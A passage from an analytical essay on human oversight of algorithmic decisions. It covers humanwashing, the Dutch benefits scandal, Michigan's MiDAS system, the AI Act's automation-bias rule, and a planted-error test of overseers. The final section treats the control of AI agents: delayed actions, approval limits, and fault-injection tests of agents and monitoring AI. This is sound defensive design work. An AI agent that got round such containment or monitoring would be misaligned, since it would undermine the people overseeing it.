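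Elish based the idea on several well-known accidents involving automated systems and on press coverage of them. Such cases can show that the wrong person is sometimes blamed, but not how often. They are also an imperfect guide to decisions about benefits or credit, where errors rarely make the news and the public may never look for someone to blame.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, focus more on what people hear before anything goes wrong. By analogy with greenwashing, they define humanwashing as the use of language that presents a product or system as favorably as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. They criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which they think conflates two meanings. Someone whose colleagues keep her "in the loop" receives information but normally doesn't have to act on it. In a control loop, such as the one that connects an operator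 to a remote robot, the operator receives information and sends instructions back. A company can use the phrase truthfully to mean that a person receives information, and let the public believe that the person also controls the system.

Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to use the phrase loosely. The AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by saying that a human was involved in its system. Companies have the same incentive under the GDPR because of its "solely automated" gap.

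Their article is conceptual and has no new data. For evidence that overseers often fail to help, they rely on Green and on Vaccaro and colleagues, and they have yet to carry out the surveys and fieldwork they propose on what people "in the loop" do. Their practical test is to ask what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it. If the human has no evident effect, they conclude that the claim is probably humanwashing. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a hospital that has never measured its doctors' effect may still have doctors who help. But the hospital has no basis for advertising them as a safeguard, which seems enough to justify the charge of humanwashing.

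### If reassured people stop appealing

Legitimacy and blame are hard to count, but wrong decisions are not. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 wrongly go against the person concerned. Without any talk of oversight, 40 per cent of those 50 people appeal and get the decision corrected. If the office then announces that a human checks every decision, and people find this so reassuring that only 10 per cent of the wrong decisions are appealed and corrected, more errors survive. All the figures here are invented:

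| Situation | Wrong decisions before appeals | Corrected on appeal | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer, 40% appealed | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Overseer who corrects nothing, 10% appealed | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Overseer who removes 17 errors, 10% appealed | 33 | 3 | 30 |

An overseer who corrects nothing therefore leaves 50% more errors than having no overseer. Even a fairly good one may leave the public no better off. If *r* is the share of errors that people would get corrected on appeal without the reassurance and *s* is the share with it, the public gains only if the overseer removes more than (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the errors, after subtracting any new errors she makes. In the example, this threshold is 0.3/0.9, or a third.

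The drop in the appeal rate from 40 to 10 per cent is a hypothesis. None of the experiments on human involvement described above tracked whether people who felt reassured appealed less, and most participants were judging imaginary systems or decisions about somebody else. Mentioning a human could instead increase appeals. In-Mind refers to studies in which people thought a human would be easier to communicate with and possibly persuade to change a decision. If mentioning a human made an appeal seem more worthwhile and raised the rate from 40 to 50 per cent, an overseer who corrected nothing would leave 25 errors instead of 30.

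When someone does not appeal, whatever the reason, others can be hurt too, because appeals are also how an institution learns that its system is faulty.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The benefit helps parents pay for formal childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving it when the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated. A risk model was one part of what went wrong, and a human was involved in the decisions it fed into.

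According to a government letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023), the model gave applications a risk score, and those with the highest scores qualified for manual handling. The benefits office withheld payment until an official had dealt with the case. A report published by the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2024) adds that the office then paid out according to the official's conclusion, adjusting the amount if necessary. The office could accurately have described this as human review of every flagged application it handled.

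In July 2020, the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Using nationality was also unnecessary, because the office had less intrusive means available, according to another government letter to the Tweede Kamer. The office stopped using the model that month. It adopted the required assessment of the model's privacy risks only in March 2021, eight months later.

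How much an official could have corrected depends partly on what she knew about why a case was flagged, which can't be inferred from the fact that she handled it. If she saw only a high score, she had to look for a problem without knowing what had raised suspicion, and she might have treated the score itself as evidence. If she knew that nationality had counted against the applicant, she could at least have ignored it when deciding on the amount.

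The reviewer could not have undone the selection in either case. When a family was flagged because of its nationality, its money was held up until her review, so it had already been waiting when she opened the file. She also could not have seen from one file whether people of some nationalities were being flagged too often. A human who checks only flagged cases acts after this kind of discrimination has occurred, and the check adds to the burden on the people flagged.

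In April 2022, the benefits office found that staff had also added the scores to the assessments of a separate team, which examined signs of abuse and helped start fraud investigations. An applicant might still have been under suspicion after an official found nothing wrong with the application.

The case supports Green's claim that a human at the end of the process cannot repair a faulty system, but it gives less support to the rest of his argument. The official accounts describe how the model worked and do not show that anyone accepted it because officials handled the flagged cases. Those officials did not end up bearing the blame either. The Dutch government resigned over the wider affair in January 2021, and the tax authority received a fine that December.

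### Michigan's fraud system

The second case comes closer to a comparison of decisions with and without human involvement. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When a claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules treated her as having intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone.

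The agency demanded that one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire. MiDAS had posted it to her online account almost a year after she stopped receiving benefits.

After the agency switched off fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it reviewed the old cases. Its final results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), do separate the two kinds of decision:

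| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

A fraud finding was therefore far more likely to survive the review if an investigator had been involved. The figures don't measure how many wrongful findings investigators prevented, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The two sets of cases also probably differed, because the agency did not assign cases at random. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), it described the cases with an investigator as involving contact with the claimant. The computer-only cases presumably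 included many people who were found to have committed fraud under the rules because they never replied. A reversal is also not quite the same as an error, since the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Neither set includes cases that people had appealed, successfully or not.

Even with these caveats, 44 per cent is a very poor result for decisions that involved a human. An interim report on about half of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain this. By then the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent, and 72 per cent of the reversals were because it had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as though she had worked in weeks when she had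 not. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Among the remaining cases, the reversal rate was about 20 per cent.

Most of the reversals in this group came from an agency practice that would have produced the wrong answer even if an investigator had applied it conscientiously. According to the court, staff could decide fraud cases themselves, but using the same logic trees as the software. Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. People expect this sort of help from a human, but the first round of human involvement had not provided it.

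It is unclear how many decisions humans made. One of the agency's witnesses testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log showed the cases moving from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and listed the changes as automatic processing.

Two private contractors then used human involvement as a defence. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had advised on it and managed the project. They argued that the claimants could not sue over automated decisions because human examiners had decided at least four of their five cases. The judge rejected this argument in 2020, reasoning that the logic trees had dictated the results no matter who applied them. This defence is the closest either case comes to the shift of responsibility that Green predicts, and it failed, at least at that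 stage of the lawsuit.

CSG had recommended that an examiner review each of the system's decisions, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with MiDAS. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. Following this advice would have involved a human in every decision but given her a strong incentive to agree with the computer.

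In Michigan, blame fell on managers, and frontline examiners do not seem to have become scapegoats. The state reassigned the agency's director, the Associated Press reported, and claimants sued her and several supervisors. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for the supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

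Michigan also shows the harm that can follow when few people appeal, though not that reassurance keeps them from appealing. Only about 7 per cent of the fraud cases from this period had been resolved through appeals. Many claimants learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline because the agency made errors in notifying them, so they would have missed it whether or not they felt reassured. The people who did appeal exposed a fault that affected others. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that by the spring of 2014 judges hearing appeals had noticed that MiDAS was ignoring records claimants had already submitted. The agency let the automatic findings continue for more than a year.

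Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Some version of that rule was clearly necessary. But the agency later reversed almost half of the 22,589 cases that went to an investigator, many of which could have satisfied the rule.

### What defenders of mandates can reply

Defenders of mandates can say that all this is evidence against poor oversight, not against mandates themselves. An investigator who could question the wage calculation and had time to telephone the claimant might have prevented most of the wrongful findings. The defenders' point is logically sound, and the call workers in Allegheny show that better oversight exists outside the laboratory. Green agrees that research on training and design could improve oversight somewhat, but doubts that it can improve it enough. He argues that institutions want consistency from an algorithm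 and flexibility from a human, and have no agreed measure of when they have combined the two successfully.

His doubts about the upper limit may prove too pessimistic, but the reply is still weak because a mandate applies to every institution, including those that do the minimum. A mandate should be judged by the worst oversight it permits as well as the best it makes possible. A law that requires a person to be present, but requires no evidence that she helps, permits both Michigan's kind of oversight and Allegheny's.

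A second objection is that removing the human may be worse than keeping ineffective oversight. The computer-only cases in Michigan support this, and Green doesn't dispute it. He rejects abandoning oversight and letting governments rely on autonomous algorithms. The disagreement is about what would happen without the mandate. If an agency would otherwise automate completely, as Michigan did, even a mediocre overseer may help. But if the agency would otherwise have had to improve the system or do without it, the mandate may have made things worse by giving it an easier option. Loomis may be an example of this, since the court gave so much weight to judicial discretion, but nobody can be sure what it would have done otherwise.

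An official who has to answer for a decision is also valuable, even if she doesn't make it more accurate. A claimant who can ask a named person for reasons has something she can't get from a logic tree. This accountability becomes a crumple zone when the official answers for choices she did not make. A Michigan investigator could have explained that the claimant's average wage showed work in a given week, but she could not have justified the averaging, because that was agency policy. Her having to answer would have been worthwhile only if the managers who set the policy had to answer too. Whether they did is debatable, since one lost her post but the courts found the supervisors not liable. This reply therefore works only where the overseer's responsibility adds to everyone else's rather than replacing it.

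The public may also be harder to reassure than critics assume. The measured effects of human involvement on trust and acceptance are mostly small, and some experiments found none. In-Mind instead describes the research as strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, though it predicts that these attitudes will change as people become more familiar with the technology. If the smaller estimates are right, appeals are unlikely to fall as steeply as in the example.

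But most of Green's argument requires only that the people who decide whether a system may be used accept human oversight as an answer to their doubts, even if the public is not reassured. Benefit claimants and defendants cannot opt out, so their continuing scepticism does little to protect them. A Wisconsin judge may consult a defendant's COMPAS score even if the defendant distrusts COMPAS completely, because the state's highest court has accepted the judge's discretion as the safeguard.

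## What kind of oversight would deserve public trust?

Courts and legislatures can accept an overseer as a safeguard without knowing whether she can correct errors. Oversight that deserved trust would give her the means to do her job but would not depend on her always doing it well. Her institution would have to expect some failures and measure how often they happen.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so the conditions describe what a person needs in order to prevent harm reliably. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to flag possible overpayments, and an official has to confirm each flag before the office cuts anyone's benefit. She could fail to meet any of the four:

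| Condition | What it means | How it can fail in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Her "reject" button returns the case to a queue, and the system flags it again the next day |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | She sees a risk score but not the wage records behind it |
| Self-control | She can decide on any available action and carry it out | After 200 nearly identical cases, her mind wanders |
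| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Her team has a target for money recovered from claimants |

Sterz and colleagues call the useless button a "pseudo-option". Requiring her to write a report whenever she rejects a flag is different, because she can still reject it. But if she expects to have trouble explaining herself, she may confirm flags that she doubts.

Epistemic access includes access to the system's input as well as an understanding of its output. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't mention the input in its list of what an overseer must be able to do. This omission matters because being able to look up families' records is probably what enabled the Allegheny call workers to catch faulty scores.

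An official's self-control depends on the job as well as on character. Officials lack it when they have not slept, or when their work is so dull that any normal person would stop paying attention.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore say that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This gives her some protection against becoming a scapegoat, because an office that blames her for a wrongful decision has to show that she had the power, knowledge and presence of mind to prevent it.

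Overseers seem to sense when they lack real influence. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern how people felt, not how well they performed, but an official who thinks her decisions make no difference has little reason to review a case carefully.

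A regulator could not use the four conditions alone to establish that oversight works. The official needs "sufficient" knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues say she has if she can achieve her objectives with it. So the regulator would have to find out whether she catches errors before it could say that she knows enough. They defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different levels of effectiveness, and leave open how much is enough. The conditions are more useful after someone finds that an overseer misses errors, because they can help identify the cause.

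### What one official cannot see

Even an official who meets all four conditions sees one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone monitors results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the organisation's legal and contractual obligations.

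A Michigan investigator who noticed that averaging had distorted a claimant's wages could at best have helped that one claimant. A systemic overseer could have seen the same calculation behind thousands of fraud findings and had the agency change it. The layers also have to communicate, because if the investigator has nobody to report the problem to, the systemic overseer may learn of it only when appeals start to succeed.

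Gaube and colleagues break the overseer's task down further. To notice a problem, she needs the relevant information, and has to pick it out from everything else on her screen and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, she needs the authority and skill to intervene, and intervening has to be feasible. If an employer's correction is on the ninth page of the claimant's file, a better screen might help her find it, but more training in benefits law would not.

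They turned the framework into a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The same could happen under the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match, especially if one sees that the other has already approved it.

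Organisations may also mean different things when they call oversight effective. Gaube and colleagues describe three standards, from least to most demanding. The first is handover, where a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the human must spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, where the human must intervene when outputs are bad and leave good ones alone, ideally so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. A benefits office whose officials take over only during a breakdown may have a good reason to employ them, but it should not tell claimants that these officials catch the system's mistakes.

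### Designing the work

People don't automatically know how to oversee a system that does their old job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every test and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and it would have removed most of the benefit of using AI.

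On reflection, the participants preferred to check only some of the tests. Some checked tests with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to be weakest. Others looked for students the AI had narrowly failed. One participant who did this felt better about the work than those who mainly took points away, because it meant protecting students from an undeserved failure.

The participants then designed their own screens. Two of the four groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, so that overseers would not feel obliged to mark them all. Participants also asked for information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a clear statement of who was responsible for what, and ways to discuss odd cases with colleagues. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". The designs were paper mock-ups, so the study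 cannot show whether they would help anyone catch more mistakes.

The choice of which cases to check affects who is protected from the system's errors. An official who reviews only proposed benefit cuts can help claimants facing a wrongful cut, but not those whose benefits the system set too low in the first place. An official who starts with the AI's least confident outputs may never look at the errors it makes with high confidence. An office could reduce both problems by also checking a random sample of all cases.

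The system can help select which decisions go to a human. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set contains one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it contains several, a human chooses between them. For certain tasks, people are more accurate when they have to choose from the set. But they then cannot correct cases where the set omits the right answer, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those the developers used to calibrate the method.

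Training could help too, particularly if overseers practise on examples of the system's errors before they use it. But Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept outputs quickly instead of examining them. An office that trains its officials to be sceptical could undo the effect by judging them on cases closed per hour.

### Can the law require people to resist automation bias?

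Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt courts will find it easy to enforce.

But the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets each official's caseload, affects how tired she is and decides what happens to her if she disagrees with the system. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that a deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers includes dealing with the causes of bias that it controls. This reading is plausible, but no court is bound to adopt it.

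Providers may also assume that adding a warning to the manual is enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its warning works has not complied. They would also require measures that reduce the bias, since some of the most promising ones, such as a lighter workload, do not raise awareness of it.

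Proving that bias influenced a decision is harder still. An official who confirms one wrong flag may have followed the system blindly, or may have read the file carefully and still made a mistake. Bias shows up only as a pattern across many decisions, and re-enacting an office's procedure as an experiment for one lawsuit would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions in which overseers worked. The system's logs could help these experts. If the logs showed that an official confirmed 400 flags in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, an expert could doubt without an experiment that she had read the files.

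The law could also lead overseers to override AI systems too often. Because automation bias is the only bias Article 14 names, a cautious provider has a reason to design a system that encourages people to override it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this focus may reflect a choice to favour human autonomy even if it leads to some human error. That defence is weak from a claimant's point of view, because she could lose a payment she is entitled to if an official overrules the system's correct finding.

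The exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision leaves another gap. Automation bias may lead people to follow an exempt system anyway, and Article 14 does not apply to it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that, after *SCHUFA*, a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have complied with Articles 14 and 26.

They say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so costly. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of known causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify. The draft European standard has a section on testing for automation bias, which suggests slightly less reluctance than they predicted, at least where providers are concerned.

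### Designing for failure

Laws and training can help people oversee well, but some overseers will remain careless, overworked or prejudiced. Laux proposes designing institutions with this in mind. He distinguishes first-degree oversight, in which a human can influence the initial decision, from second-degree oversight, in which a human can only correct it later. The official who confirms a flag before the office cuts a benefit is a first-degree overseer, while an auditor who studies the logs and a tribunal that hears an appeal are second-degree overseers.

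Overseers of either kind can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An official may know benefits law well but want to meet her target. An auditor may understand statistics but hope the office will hire him again next year.

Laux's answer is institutionalised distrust, which means designing checks on the assumption that officials and overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thinks that trust can grow in democracies precisely because elections, courts and separated powers protect citizens who trust the wrong people. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the oversight of AI:

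| Principle | What it could mean for a benefits office | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office shows with evidence that its officials can do the job | People may disagree about what a good outcome is |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that none depends on pleasing the office | A new auditor knows less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Several officials decide a case together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
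| Limited competence of institutions | No auditor or regulator holds unchecked power | Power may pass to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal or sue when oversight fails | They need to know when and why it failed |
| Transparency | The office publishes how oversight works and how well | Lay people have to be able to understand it |

("Competence" in the fourth principle means legal power, not skill.)

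Laux accepts that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for the office to win them over, but it removes people just as they have learned how the system works. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill. He expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He developed the principles primarily for public institutions, so a regulator would have to impose something similar on a private lender.

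Collective decisions show how much can depend on the details. Laux thinks that two people are almost always too few for a group to benefit from combining its members' judgements, and that a third should join them. Suppose three of BetterTogether's doctors judge every plan independently and the majority decides. As in the more favourable version of the example, each doctor alone would catch 40 per cent of DocBot's errors and wrongly overrule 2 per cent of its good plans. If *p* is the chance that one doctor overrules a given plan, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

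3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For wrong plans, *p* is 0.4 and the result is about 0.35, so the group catches slightly fewer errors than one doctor would. For good plans, *p* is 0.02 and the result is about 0.001. Out of 1,000 patients, the group would correct 35 wrong plans and spoil one good plan, while a single doctor would correct 40 and spoil 18. BetterTogether would give 934 patients the right plan instead of 922, but it would take three times as much of doctors' time.

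If each doctor caught more than half of the errors, a majority vote would improve the catch rate as well. But the calculation holds only if the doctors make independent mistakes. In practice, all three would see the same plausible plan from DocBot and might overlook the same flaw, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

The right voting rule for human reviewers depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Under the AI Act's biometric rule, either of two people can block a match by refusing to confirm it. If each independently rejects 40 per cent of false matches and 2 per cent of true ones, the pair will reject 64 per cent of false matches and about 4 per cent of true ones. Rejecting more true matches in order to catch more false ones makes sense if a false match could send somebody to jail, but not if it only means that a traveller has to show her passport.

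### Evidence before adoption

Green would apply the demand for justification earlier and more strictly. He would first require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. If evidence about the overseers did not exist, the agency would have to produce it through experiments with people and the algorithm together.

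Green's proposal requires the agency to show that the overseer it appoints can do the job, whereas a typical mandate leaves critics to show that she cannot. If Michigan's unemployment agency had needed to test its investigators before 2013, it might have found that they were applying the same faulty wage calculation as the computer. It could also have learned that it should not automate fraud findings at all. None of Laux's principles requires anyone to consider that possibility before the system is running.

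Approval before adoption also has weaknesses. An experiment with rested volunteers may be a poor guide to how the same staff perform two years later, when the office has cut their numbers and the provider has updated the system. Voters may also approve a system that treats a minority badly, and people who claim benefits or face a bail hearing are usually a minority. In that case, approval gives the system legitimacy without improving its decisions. Laux's courts, appeals and rotating auditors would still be necessary after a favourable vote, as would new evidence.

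### A test with planted errors

Much of this evidence could come from a fairly simple test. An independent tester collects closed cases in which experts have established the right decision, and changes the names and dates so officials will not recognise them. She attaches a wrong AI output to 200 of the cases and mixes them with the office's real work over several months. The officials know tests take place but not which cases are tests, and software prevents the test cases from affecting anyone's payments.

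If the officials catch 120 of the 200 errors, their catch rate is 60 per cent. Because 200 errors are only a sample, the tester should also report a margin of uncertainty. An approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.6 ± 0.068

or about 53 to 67 per cent. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true rate. With only 50 planted errors, the interval would run from about 46 to 74 per cent, which is too wide to tell a decent office from a poor one. The formula also treats the cases as independent. If a few officials handled all of them and differed a lot in skill, the result would say less about the office as a whole.

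One precedent is threat image projection, airport security software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. An official who reviews AI outputs also has to find rare problems among many harmless cases.

Planted errors also help with the problem Bastani and Cachon describe, in which a careful overseer and a careless one produce the same results because the AI so rarely errs. Suppose each official receives ten planted errors in a year. An official who approves everything unread will miss all ten, while one who catches 60 per cent of errors has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. A manager could therefore tell them apart.

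### Measuring the damage as well

Because a catch rate ignores the right outputs that officials spoil, the tester also needs test cases in which the AI's output is right. Suppose she includes 1,000 of these and the officials wrongly overrule 25, a wrongful override rate of 2.5 per cent. Whether these officials improve decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected in 1,000 decisions | Right outputs spoiled | Net change in right decisions | Approximate 95% interval |
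|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 23 | +38 | +26 to +49 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | +6 | −4 to +16 |
| 99% | 6 | 25 | −19 | −28 to −9 |

(The table uses unrounded figures to calculate the net change and assumes that the officials' two rates stay the same.)

The same officials clearly help with the first system and do harm with the last, but the test is too small to show which they do with the second. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wrongful override rate, because it applies to many more decisions. A tester who can afford a larger test should therefore add more correct outputs before adding more errors. An office that considers one kind of mistake much worse than the other should say so in advance and weight the results accordingly.

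The tester should also divide the results by group. If officials catch 70 of the 100 errors she planted in the files of claimants born in the country and 50 of the 100 she planted in immigrants' files, the overall catch rate is still 60 per cent. The 20-point gap between the groups has an interval of about 7 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The planted errors have to resemble those the system makes. Officials may notice a wage with an extra zero much more easily than a plausible but outdated address. The tester could use errors uncovered by earlier appeals and audits, though these are only the errors that somebody was able to detect. She should report results separately for faulty data, misapplied rules and wrong predictions, because officials who are good at spotting one kind may be bad at another. She should also spread the test cases thinly. If a third of the files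 in one week contained errors, officials would become suspicious and do better than usual.

Correcting errors is only one reason to have an overseer, and the same method works for at least one other. To find out whether officials take objections seriously, a tester could submit some well-founded objections and some weak ones, and see whether the officials can tell them apart. But the office would have to ask real claimants whether they felt that anybody had listened to them.

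### Who should test, and what they should publish

Neither the provider nor the deployer should choose the errors used in the test, since each would benefit from easy ones. A regulator could run the test itself or appoint an auditor, and change auditors every few years, as Laux suggests. The auditor's fee should not depend on the result or come from a contract that the office can decline to renew.

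The US memorandum M-25-21 already requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. A regulator could extend such tests to measure overseers' catch rate and wrongful override rate.

The published results should include:

- the AI system's error rate without an overseer
- the overseers' catch rate and wrongful override rate, with intervals and by group
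- the kinds of errors that the tester planted and how she established the right answers
- how long officials usually spent on a case, and how long it took to correct a mistake
- the date of the test and any later change to the system or the staff

The office should have to publish bad results too. It should report averages for teams large enough that nobody can identify an individual, because officials might otherwise fear the test more than the mistakes. The office also needs to put the result into words that a claimant can understand and use without training in statistics, such as "Our officials caught 60 of every 100 mistakes we planted, and wrongly changed 25 of every 1,000 correct decisions."

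Publication should have consequences. A regulator could set a minimum net improvement and give an office that misses it some time to change its staffing or its system. If the office still fails, it should no longer be allowed to count human review as a safeguard, and would have to justify using the system on other grounds.

### What the test would miss

The test requires right answers, but people do not always agree on them, particularly when rights are at stake. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from research by Langer and colleagues, in which a provider says that its hiring system treats a group fairly if the group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's own standard. But it would have passed if it had selected one more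 woman, and the employer may conclude that the process was fair. European courts have relied more on context than on a fixed number to identify discrimination. Judicial decisions have no right answer outside the legal process, since only another legal procedure can establish that a judge was wrong.

This is a good reason not to plant "errors" about which reasonable people disagree, but a weaker reason not to test at all. Nobody disputes that a woman should not lose a loan because of somebody else's debt, and many of Michigan's wrongful findings involved facts of this kind. For contested cases, a tester could publish how often experts disagreed and leave those cases out of the catch rate. An office might still concentrate on the mistakes it is scored on and neglect the rest. A good score would therefore be evidence only that officials catch clear mistakes, not that they protect people's rights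 more broadly.

Cost is a practical objection. In the example, the officials would spend 200 hours reviewing 1,200 test cases at ten minutes each. If three experts also spend 20 minutes each establishing the right answer in every case, they need another 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's full-time work. A national benefits agency could easily afford this, compared with the cost of reviewing 40,000 fraud findings afterwards, but a small clinic could not. Clinics that use the same system could share a set of test cases, which would remove most of the cost of the experts. Each clinic would still have to test its own staff, because workloads and training differ.

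A single test would also miss a gradual loss of skill. Repeated tests could reveal the decline but would not reverse it. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. They cite an observational study of this risk among endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

One remedy is to have staff decide some cases themselves. BetterTogether's doctors are right 80 per cent of the time alone, while DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time. If the doctors decided 100 of every 1,000 cases without DocBot, the hospital would make ten more mistakes. It could avoid most of these by letting the doctors decide first and then showing them DocBot's plan. The doctors would still get the practice, and they could take a second look at the cases where they and DocBot disagreed. The hospital would have to pay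 for the extra time for as long as it used the system, and should include this cost when calculating DocBot's savings.

### Systems that act too fast to review

The planted-error test does not suit AI agents, which may carry out dozens of steps before anyone checks their work. If a benefits office's agents handled 1,000 claims a day and took 40 actions on each, an official who spent ten seconds on every action would need about 111 hours to review one day's claims. Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact. Such systems may also need "containment architectures", which are limits on the agents' actions that are set before the system is put to use.

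A benefits office could let its AI agents collect records and draft letters but make them wait before they stop a payment. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents wrongly stop 50 payments an hour, and the staff discover the fault after six hours. Without a delay, 300 claimants lose their money. If every stop takes effect only after 24 hours, the staff can cancel all 300 in time. The staff don't have to work faster than the agents for this to succeed, but someone has to be watching the totals and have the authority to halt the agents.

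Requiring human approval for each serious action is the more familiar solution, but it can bring back the old problem of approval without careful review. If the agents request approval 400 times a day, careful review at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, the daily work of eight or nine officials. If the office assigns only two, they will end up approving requests they haven't properly reviewed. The office should therefore allow the agents to take only as many serious actions as its staff can review properly.

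Oversight of this kind needs a different test. A tester could take a copy of the office's system and introduce a fault that makes an agent stop payments it should leave alone. She would then record whether the limits held, how long it took somebody to notice, and how many claimants would have lost money in the meantime. If the office also uses AI to monitor its agents, the tester should make the monitoring system fail as well. Laux would require the office to disclose this use of AI, since claimants told that a human oversees the agents will otherwise assume that the human does the monitoring.
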